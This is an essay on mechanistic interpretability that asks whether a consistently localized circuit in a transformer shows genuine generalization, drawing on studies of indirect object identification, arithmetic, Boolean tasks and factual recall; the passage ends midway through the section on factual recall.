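# Is a Consistently Localized Mechanism Evidence of Genuine Generalization?

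## Localization, consistency and generalization

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers often find that the same few parts of a network matter on nearly every input for a task, such as adding two numbers or picking the right name to end a sentence. Some take this as a sign that the network has learned a general procedure for the task and has not merely stored answers. The strength of that inference depends on what "localized", "consistent" and "generalizes" mean, and researchers use each of these words in several senses.

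### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. For every token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that at first encodes only the token and its place in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and these are the components in which researchers usually locate a mechanism. A component computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ as a running sum, which in simplified notation is:

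$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, and the other terms are what each layer's heads and MLP block have added to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. They say that a component "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the vector by a learned matrix and "writes to" it when it adds its output to the vector. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

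Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of what it reads from that position and all earlier ones, then writes a transformed version of the average to the current position. An MLP block transforms what the residual stream holds at each position separately. Because the logits are computed from a sum of component outputs, a researcher can calculate each component's direct contribution to them, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A component also affects the logits indirectly by changing what later components read, and measuring this indirect effect requires an intervention.

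### Ablation, patching and circuits

The standard example is a task called indirect object identification. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict the next word. The right answer is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads, gets this right. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 generated sentences. The paper also describes a simple method that would solve the task: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

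To find out which heads the task depends on, Wang and colleagues removed heads' contributions, a method called ablation, and measured how much worse the model performed. The crudest form of ablation sets a component's output to zero, but later components may depend on that output's usual average value, so zeroing it can disrupt behavior unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name appears at a certain position, but not which name it is or whether it has occurred before.

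In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one sentence, saves a component's output, and inserts it while the model runs on a second sentence. If the answer shifts towards the first sentence's answer, the component was carrying information that distinguishes the two sentences. The choice of sentence pair determines what the test measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that replacing a name with a random one changes the model's task from producing the right name to preferring it over a random name.

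A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task. The usual check is to ablate everything outside the circuit. With $m$ as the difference in logits between the competing answers, Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

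where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move that signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John". Three name-mover heads near the end of the network then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. These heads copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers passed names through the weights of these heads alone, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The circuit also contains backup heads, which do little unless the name movers are ablated.

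### Reading out, intervening, editing

When researchers say that a behaviour is localized, they may mean that they can read the relevant information at some place in the network, change the behaviour by intervening there, or change it by editing the network there. Both the evidence and the places differ across these three meanings.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a component's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what a probe could read with what affected the output of an image transformer they had trained to count objects. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations left the model's answer unchanged.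 In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but patching a single object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. The experiment used one small model and artificial images. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar difference in a language model, using a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Features selected by a method that also took account of how they activate changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as the features best aligned with the probe.

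Localizing a fact by intervention also does little to predict where editing it will work. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, could recall correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject of the sentence, restored the clean activations layer by layer, and recorded which layers brought back the right answer. They then edited the fact by changing weights in various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the restoration results raised that to only 94.8%.

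Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, got a starker result. A probe had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 heads as where truthfulness was localized, and a simple edit worked much better at those heads than at random ones. But when the researchers optimized the edit for each location, 16 random heads often did just as well, and so did 5 of 24 single heads chosen at random. The shared stream helps explain this. Anything written to it is available to every later component, so a well-chosen addition can steer the output from many places, including some that normally play no part in the behaviour.

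Consistent localization means that the same parts of a model are causally important on most inputs of a task. Localization by intervention is the sense relevant to inferring a general procedure.

### Consistent across inputs, training runs or tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured consistency across inputs for five language models and six tasks. For each of 1,000 inputs, they listed the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance, then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared on at least half of the lists. This circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an individual list by one method of estimating importance and 78.4% by another. The figures depend heavily on how often a component must recur to be counted and on how finely the model is divided. With the first method, the components that appeared on every list covered 38.5% on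 average. When the units were individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, the common set covered about 4%. Components can also recur without being especially important to the task. When the models evaluated Boolean expressions, the same components recurred across inputs, but ablating them did little more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and makeup.

Consistency across training runs is a separate matter. Two copies of a network trained on the same data from different random starting values can perform equally well but work differently inside. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten such runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, on indirect object identification. All ten were between 91 and 99% accurate. The researchers measured how many heads they had to patch at the end of the sentence to make the model give another sentence's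 answer at least nine times in ten. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

Even when retraining produces the same type of attention head, the head may be in a different place. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token and found that they formed at about the same point in every training run, but in different layers. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) matched heads across retrained models by what they attend to and found the worst matches in the middle layers. So however consistent a result is across inputs, it may still describe only one particular network.

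Finding the same components across different tasks is evidence against a task-specific mechanism. If the components that matter for addition also matter for every other task, identifying them reveals little about how the model adds. A circuit's specificity is the degree to which it matters more for its own task than for others. Li and Subramani measured it as the accuracy lost on a task after ablating its own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost on that task after ablating the circuits of the other five. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method and 5.4 with the other. Most of the overlap came from MLP blocks that appeared in nearly every circuit. Some sharing is informative, though, because two tasks can have a step in common. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites intervention experiments by Merullo and colleagues (2024) that found common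 steps in indirect object identification and a task about coloured objects.

### Degrees of generalization

The weakest test of generalization uses held-out sentences that follow the same pattern as the training examples but contain new names. Mueller and colleagues reserve such a set, with unseen names and objects, to check whether a circuit found on some sentences also works on others.

A harder test uses longer or recombined inputs, such as sums with more digits than any in training, or familiar steps in a new order. Shifted inputs, which break a regularity that all the earlier examples shared, are harder still. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) shifted the running example by inserting "Mary was happy" between the two clauses. Both names then occur twice, so a method that drops repeated names has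 none left to output. GPT-2 small still gave the right name the higher logit about 89% of the time, though the average margin fell from 3.48 to 2.12, and to 1.23 with a third "Mary". When the researchers searched for circuits again on the altered sentences, they found every head of the original circuit, with some added connections, even though the three-step method could not have produced the answer.

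Very different ways of doing a task can all succeed on held-out inputs of the same kind, as two-digit addition shows. Column addition solves 47 + 38 by adding 7 + 8 = 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which gives 85. This is a general procedure, meaning one method that gives the right answer across the whole range of the task, and the same steps work for twenty-digit numbers.

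A lookup table stores "47 + 38 = 85" as an entry. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough for a network to store them all. Such a table gives correct answers only for the pairs it contains, so testing the network on pairs held back from training would show that it had memorized its answers.

A patchwork of heuristics is harder to detect. Suppose one rule is that numbers ending in 7 and 8 have a sum ending in 5, and another is that a number from 45 to 49 plus a number from 35 to 39 is between 80 and 88. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so together the rules give 85. A hundred rules for last digits and 324 for pairs of ranges get all 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers right, including pairs absent from training, provided the model learned each rule from other pairs. None of these rules carries a digit, and none of the range rules applies to 147 + 38, so only a test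 outside the two-digit range can distinguish the patchwork from column addition.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) tested how a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 adds numbers of one to eight digits. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers, so that the longer one came second, changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, although the order doesn't matter in column addition. Sun also ranked the network's connections by importance for each combination of lengths. At one similarity threshold, the rankings fell into roughly five families, which partly matched the jumps in accuracy. At a looser threshold, they all belonged to one family. Whether the model uses "the same circuit" for all lengths therefore depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same.

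A network could store a lookup table in a single MLP block, and every sum would then depend on that block. Another network could carry out column addition with spare copies of a part (redundancy) or with differently built parts that do the same job (degeneracy), and the components that matter might then vary from one input to the next. Whether consistent localization can occur without generalization is a separate question from whether generalization can occur without consistent localization.

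## The argument from a consistent circuit to a general procedure

Suppose the same few heads and MLP blocks turn out to matter on nearly every sum in a test set. To conclude that the model has learned a general procedure for addition, a researcher needs three premises:

1. A network that solves a task by a general procedure uses the same parts on every input.
2. A network that solves it by memorization or a patchwork of heuristics uses different parts on different inputs.
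3. Discovery methods report the parts that the network really uses.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2. If memorization and patchworks never produce consistent localization, then finding it rules them out, whether or not premise 1 is true. Premise 1 instead supports inferring the lack of a general procedure from an inconsistent circuit. Both inferences need premise 3, because researchers can observe a circuit only through a discovery method.

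Premises 1 and 2 are false as rules without exceptions. Column addition has a step that runs only when the digits in a column add up to ten or more, so the parts that do the carrying would matter for 47 + 38 but not for 41 + 32. And if a lookup table were stored in a single MLP block, that same block would matter for every problem. The premises are more plausible as claims about what usually happens, and in that form they can make a general procedure more likely without proving that there is one.

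### How much support consistency gives

Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a network has a general procedure and $C$ the finding that its circuit is consistent. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(G \mid C)}{P(\neg G \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid G)}{P(C \mid \neg G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the finding favours the hypothesis. Nobody has measured these probabilities for real networks, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose consistency has probability 0.9 in networks with a general procedure and 0.3 in networks without one. The ratio is then 3, and a researcher who starts at even odds ends up 75% confident. If the probability in networks without a general procedure is 0.8 instead, the ratio is only 1.125, and the researcher ends up 53% confident. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to look for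 consistent circuits in networks already known to have memorized or patched together their answers.

Failing to find consistency can be more informative than finding it. In the first case above, it lowers the probability of a general procedure from 50% to 12.5%, and in the second, from 50% to 33%. An unreliable discovery method weakens the evidence whether or not it finds consistency. If the method is wrong one time in five, the first case's probabilities of finding consistency, 0.9 with a general procedure and 0.3 without one, become 0.74 and 0.38. A report of consistency then raises the probability of a general procedure from 50% to 66%.

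### Circuit stability

Sun gives the fullest defence of the inference, starting from the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. A strong model should apply one algorithm to strings of any length. A model that learned a separate algorithm for each length would eventually run out of capacity and fail on anything longer. This is a good reason to expect a model to fail if its method changes with length, but a weaker reason to expect it to succeed if its method stays the same, because a model that counted the ones in only the last eight digits would also use the same parts at every length.

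To measure how much a circuit changes, Sun avoids drawing a sharp line between the connections that belong to it and those that don't. Each connection $e$ gets a number instead:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct answer, $L$ is a measure of performance, and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with connection $e$ ablated. The number is the average change in performance that ablating $e$ causes. Sun calls the whole list of these numbers a soft circuit.

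The next step is to divide the task into subtasks, for instance by the number of digits in each operand, and compute a soft circuit $c_s$ for each subtask $s$. There may be several sensible ways to divide a task. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable over a collection $\mathscr{P}$ of such divisions if

$$\inf_{S \in \mathscr{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\left[K(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

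For each division $S$, one draws random pairs of subtasks, choosing common subtasks more often, and averages the similarity $K$ of their soft circuits. The model's stability is the lowest of these averages.

For $K$, Sun uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two soft circuits rank the connections. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four connections, swapping the top two gives 0.8. Every place in the ranking counts equally, which is a problem in large models. Gemma-2-2b, the model in Sun's addition study, has more than 79,000 connections, and Sun's conventional circuit for a subtask contains the top 200. If those 200 fell to the bottom of the ranking while the others kept their order, the correlation would still be about 0.985. The correlation can therefore be high even when the connections that matter most have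 completely changed, and it can be low because of changes among thousands of connections that hardly matter.

### Three case studies

In the addition study, Sun treated each of the 64 combinations of operand lengths as a subtask and called two circuits equivalent if their correlation was at least 0.6. This gave about five families: operands of equal length, operands whose lengths differ by one digit, a longer first operand, a longer second operand, and a single-digit second operand. Sun takes the gaps of more than 20 points between swapped lengths as a sign that the model had not learned that $a + b = b + a$. A model that had learned this could swap the operands before adding and would treat both orders alike.

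Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer. For two of the families, an exponential curve fitted the decline with an $R^2$ above 0.99, although the curve has three adjustable parameters and each fit covered at most eight subtasks. The study supports the inference from an unstable circuit to a missing general procedure, but it can't show that a stable circuit would have meant reliable addition, because Gemma-2-2b had neither a stable circuit across operand lengths nor reliable addition.

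The second study tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Boolean expressions. Adding parentheses to a chain of "not" doesn't change its value, so "not not True" and "not (not True)" are both true. If a model had learned this, Sun expected it to use the same circuit with and without parentheses. Phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added the parentheses.

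Parentheses can change the answer when an expression contains "and". "Not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. Sun expected a good model to use different circuits for these expressions depending on whether they had parentheses. Phi-1.5 did, and its accuracy stayed about the same. Expressions that also contained "or" gave the same result. Sun concludes that more stability is not always better and that its value depends on what one already knows about the task.

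This concession weakens the argument considerably. Phi-1.5 changed circuits in all three groups of expressions, but it failed in only one and performed well in the other two. Sun could tell which change was a bad sign only by already knowing Boolean logic. It is also not obvious that a good model should change circuits at all. An ordinary program for evaluating expressions runs the same code whether or not there are parentheses, as premise 1 would lead us to expect of a general procedure.

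In the third study, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b judged whether statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" were plausible (Cazorla is a soccer player). Sun compared ordinary prompting with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy and circuit stability in both models. But sports statements have no natural subtasks, so Sun split them at random into five groups. As Sun acknowledges, random groups come from the same distribution, so comparing their circuits measures the variance of the estimate. The longer chain-of-thought answers may have given the discovery method more tokens to average over, which would make the circuits look more alike even if the model judged the statements in the same way.

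All three studies report correlations, on four models and three tasks. Sun calls the results preliminary and suggests only a potential causal link between unstable circuits and failures to generalize.

### A test across number formats

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) have since run a larger test in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, the researchers estimated how much each neuron in the MLP blocks contributed to the model's choice between the answer to a problem, such as 44 + 22, and the answer to the same problem with the sign flipped, 44 − 22. They defined each format's circuit as the 1% of neurons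 that contributed most.

The English circuit overlapped most with the circuit for digits, followed by the Spanish and then the Italian circuit, and accuracy followed the same order. The overlaps were small. Of the neurons in either circuit, 14.5% were in both for English and about 7% for Italian. Models with more overlap were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 in English and 0.58 in Spanish, but the correlation of 0.47 in Italian was not significant.

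De Varda and colleagues could also predict success on individual problems. An answer in words was almost always wrong when the digit circuit contributed little to it, and more likely, though not certain, to be right when the circuit contributed a lot. They conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success. In the invented probabilities above, too, not finding the expected circuit changes the odds more than finding it does.

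To check that the effect was causal, they ran the models on the sign-flipped problems and overwrote the circuit's activations with those from the original problems. The more this shifted a model back towards its original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the original problem. This relationship held in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and was statistically significant in 32 of those. However, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted accuracy about as well as the circuit did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian.

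This is good evidence that sharing a circuit is associated with success in a new format. It does not establish that the shared circuit carries out a general procedure, and de Varda and colleagues say they cannot infer an algorithm from the neurons involved. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that a compact set of neurons that implement arithmetic heuristics recurs in symbolic sums, code and word problems. So a patchwork of heuristics can use the same neurons across formats, contrary to premise 2. Writing "forty-four" for 44 also leaves the numbers the same size, so a patchwork that works for three-digit numbers could pass this test and fail on longer ones. Predicting performance on longer numbers may require knowing which variables the circuit represents as well as where it is.

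*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* notes that earlier studies show circuits can carry over between tasks and prompts, but it cautions researchers against assuming that a circuit will or will not be reused in a new setting.

### Do duplicate mechanisms generalize worse?

If a model uses two different circuits to carry out the same algorithm, Sun's measure would count it as unstable even though its procedure never changed. Sun considers this a strength of the measure, because a model with duplicate mechanisms takes longer to describe and a longer description gives a looser generalization bound. By Occam's razor, Sun argues, we should prefer the model without duplicates.

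A generalization bound is a guarantee that a model's error on new data will not exceed its training error by more than a certain amount. A standard bound based on description length is

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $|h|$ is the length in bits of the description of the model in a code chosen before training, $m$ is the number of training examples, and the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Take a model with no training error, a million examples and $\delta = 0.05$. A description of 100,000 bits guarantees an error below about 19%. If duplicate mechanisms doubled the length, the guarantee would weaken to about 26%. The actual error could be 1% in both cases, because the bound is only a ceiling.

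If a network with two mechanisms for addition gives the same answer to every input as a network with one, both make the same mistakes, however long their descriptions are. An exact copy of a mechanism also adds only the few bits needed to say "repeat this part", so the argument has little force against redundancy. It has more against degeneracy, because two differently built mechanisms each need their own description. But the error is determined by the function from inputs to answers, and one can describe that function using only the shorter mechanism.

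A bound could still be useful if it rose and fell with the real error. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) suggests judging bounds this way, even when they are far too large to serve as numerical estimates. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) also calls many bounds numerically vacuous and tests whether they can predict which of two networks generalizes better.

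Attempts to predict generalization from measurements of a trained network have had mixed results at best. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) found that many measures based on the size of a network's weights correlated negatively with generalization, while measures of how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights did better. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for networks with far more parameters than they need, no bound computed from the training data and the trained network alone can be close to the true error in every case.

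These bounds also assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. The important test of a general procedure is on inputs of a different kind. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ran such a test on 48 image classifiers, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained each classifier on three of the styles, tested it on the fourth, and checked how well different measures predicted the classifiers' ranking by accuracy on that fourth style. A measure from PAC-Bayes bounds, which are closely related to description-length bounds, had a rank correlation of 0.44 with that accuracy. Another complexity measure, based on the spectra of the weight matrices, had a correlation of −0.19.

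A comparison of circuits did far better, at 0.88. Circuits predicted generalization well where the complexity measures did not, which supports Sun's empirical claim but undermines the theoretical reason for it. Banerjee and colleagues' score measures more than consistency, however. It is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. A network that used one circuit for every class would therefore be perfectly consistent but score zero. The need for the second term fits with Li and Subramani's finding that circuits in language models were often consistent without being specific to their task.

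### What the discovery methods report

Ablating tens of thousands of connections one at a time would take too long, so Sun estimated the effects using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This method approximates all the ablations at once using gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Premise 3 depends on how well such methods work.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first calculated the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly. Even so, the effect of a typical connection varied between inputs for the same task, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With a simpler gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

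Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples and ran the discovery procedure on each. On average, two of the resulting circuits for the same model and task shared 56% of the connections found in either. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 80%. The researchers' choice of settings could matter more than the data. For one Llama model completing a date range with a later year, one combination of settings produced a circuit that overlapped only 8.6% with the median circuit. They note that a stable core of important connections may still exist, because their overlap measure gives marginal and central connections equal weight.

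Noise of this kind makes a circuit look less consistent than it is, and some of the instability Sun measured probably comes from it. But I would not expect noise alone to group 64 addition subtasks by operand length.

 

The method used to find circuits can also make them consistent. In two Gemma 2 models, Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits, whatever the task. The circuits that EAP-IG and a second method found for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. The choice of method therefore affected the circuits more than the choice of task did.

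One remedy is to keep only the parts of a circuit that are still selected when the examples change. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a discovery method on many random subsets of the examples and keep the parts that it selects almost every time. They prove that, with high confidence, these selections would stay the same if a limited number of examples were added to the full set, deleted or replaced. On images unlike those used for discovery, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had fewer neurons. This guarantee strengthens premise 3, but it concerns the stability of the discovery process, so a circuit for a lookup table could also receive it.

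### Shared units for agreement across languages

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) applies related reasoning to grammar. The study covered 67 English grammatical phenomena in seven language models, using 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. A unit here is a single entry of the residual-stream vector after a particular layer. For each phenomenon, the researchers picked the 1% of units whose activation differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

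When the researchers split the sentences in half and selected units separately on each half, the two sets overlapped by 63 to 95%, depending on the phenomenon, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on held-out sentences by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma 3. But accuracy did not fall significantly more for phenomena with more consistent units (the correlation was 0.16), so consistency was a poor guide to causal importance.

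Different kinds of agreement, such as "the keys are" and "these keys", tended to share more units with each other than with other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues infer that agreement is a meaningful category within the models and that its different forms draw on shared resources. They then used Gemma 3 to extend the analysis to subject-verb agreement across 90 languages. The overlap between two languages ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to none for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, overlap rose with syntactic similarity (rank correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 pairs).

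If Gemma 3 had one procedure for agreement in all languages, premise 1 implies that overlap would be high between all of them. Many of the values are low, which is evidence against a single procedure. The correlation fits a weaker hypothesis, that related languages share part of a mechanism. It also fits the possibility that related languages share vocabulary, word endings or a script, and that the selected units respond to those. The 1,586 pairs are also not independent observations, because each language appears in dozens of them.

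Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational and call for further interventions on the shared units. One intervention would be to ablate the units selected in Czech and measure the damage to agreement in Serbo-Croatian and in Tamil. Another test would be to check whether Gemma 3 handles agreement more accurately in languages that share more units, since the 57-language comparison relates overlap to grammatical similarity, not performance.

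## Consistent localization without a general procedure

Premise 2 is that a network without a general procedure uses different parts on different inputs. Testing this requires measuring consistency in networks that clearly lack such a procedure. The easiest such networks to find are models that can barely do the task.

### Consistent circuits in models that fail

Li and Subramani tested five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and Qwen3. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. With $C_i$ as the top-10% list for input $i$ and $S$ as the task's circuit (the components on at least half of the lists), two of the study's measures are

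$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|} \qquad\qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{a_{\text{control}} - a_{S}}{a_{\text{intact}}}$$

Reuse is the average share of an input's list that belongs to the circuit. Necessity compares the model's accuracy after ablating the circuit, $a_S$, with its accuracy after ablating a random control set of the same number of heads and MLP blocks from outside the circuit. If the intact model scores 80%, and accuracy falls to 60% after the control ablation and to 20% after the circuit ablation, necessity is 0.5. The specificity gap compares the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating another task's circuit.

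Li and Subramani computed all three for whole components and for single neurons inside the MLP blocks. They used EAP-IG and a second discovery method, relevance patching (RelP), which estimates the same kind of effect with a modified gradient.

| Unit and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
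| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were consistent but not specific. With RelP they were also hardly necessary, since ablating them did only slightly more harm than ablating random components of the same kinds. Neurons showed the opposite pattern. These figures come from setting outputs to zero, but replacing outputs with their averages gave similar results, with component gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

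Some of the consistency follows from how the lists are made. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block, which makes 234 components and a list of 24. EAP-IG scores MLP blocks so highly in this model that the average list for an addition problem held 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 share at least 22, so the lists would overlap by more than 90% even if the problems were unrelated. Reuse in this model was between 91% and 100% on every task. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean expressions and for indirect object identification were identical. The necessity figures for Gemma also deserve little weight, because the addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and leaves only two from which to draw a control set of the same makeup.

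The Boolean task is the clearest case against premise 2. Gemma 2 2B got 64% of the expressions right on the set used to find the circuit and 51% on the held-out set, where chance is 50%. Its components were still at least 91% consistent. Low necessity is expected here because the model had almost no accuracy above chance for the ablation to destroy. But the consistency can't reflect a general procedure for Boolean logic, because the model can barely do Boolean logic. EAP-IG ranks components by their effect on the probability of the right answer, and some components will always make up the top 10%, whether or not the model can do the task.

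Measurements taken during training support the same conclusion. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a small model with publicly released copies from throughout its training, and used a stricter rule that a component had to appear on 95% of the lists. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task, and then fell. For most of the remaining trillions of tokens, it was between 7 and 19% for addition and between 0 and 7% for Boolean expressions. The model was near chance on addition, the science questions and the colour questions for most of this time, so reuse peaked before it could do these tasks. The last phase of training, on selected data, is a partial exception, because accuracy on the colour questions jumped from 38 to 98% and reuse rose to 30–33%, still below the early peak.

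### Machinery that every task needs

Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that all six circuits shared in Llama 3.2 3B to see what they do. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head gave 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the text was about. Researchers call such a head an attention sink, since it seems to attend to the marker when it has no information to retrieve from other tokens. Another head attended to the tokens the answer depended on, such as the digits in a sum, the truth values in a Boolean expression, or the names in a sentence about Mary and John.

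The MLP blocks probably do equally general work, such as turning tokens into vectors that later layers can use. Li and Subramani offer this as a plausible explanation but did not analyse the blocks. If this is right, the consistency needs no further explanation. A step the model performs on all text will matter on every sum, and just as much whether the model then looks up the answer, guesses it or works it out by column addition.

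The ablation results fit this account. For each pair of tasks, the researchers separated the components common to both circuits from those found in only one, this time counting only components that appeared on every list. Removing the common components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found in only one task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as it hurt that task, or more.

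Li and Subramani also raise a more favourable reading. Training may push a model towards reusable operations, such as finding the relevant item in a passage, and a model built from these might generalize well because it can apply them to new material. The head that attends to digits, truth values and names may perform such an operation. If so, the evidence that it is general is that it does similar work on six different tasks. Its recurrence within one task doesn't show this, because an attention sink would recur in the same way.

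A defender of premise 2 can reply that it was meant only for parts that do the task itself, and that shared machinery should be excluded first. So better test cases are those where researchers have located the parts that store the answers.

### Factual recall

Facts make a good test because no rule can produce most of them. Nothing about the words "Space Needle" implies Seattle, so a model that correctly completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" must have stored the answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves such answers. They devised causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Hase and colleagues later ran on GPT-J.

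Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring one clean vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues also restored a clean vector while holding the MLP blocks at that token in their noisy state. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs in their noisy state made no comparable difference. The MLP blocks in the middle layers therefore seemed to perform the recall.

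Meng and colleagues propose that these blocks work as an associative memory, which is close to a literal lookup table. The second weight matrix of an MLP block, $W$, receives a vector $k$ that identifies the subject (the key) and returns a vector $v$ that encodes what the model has stored about it (the value). In the simplest case, where all keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other,

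$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top} \qquad \text{so that} \qquad W k_j = v_j$$

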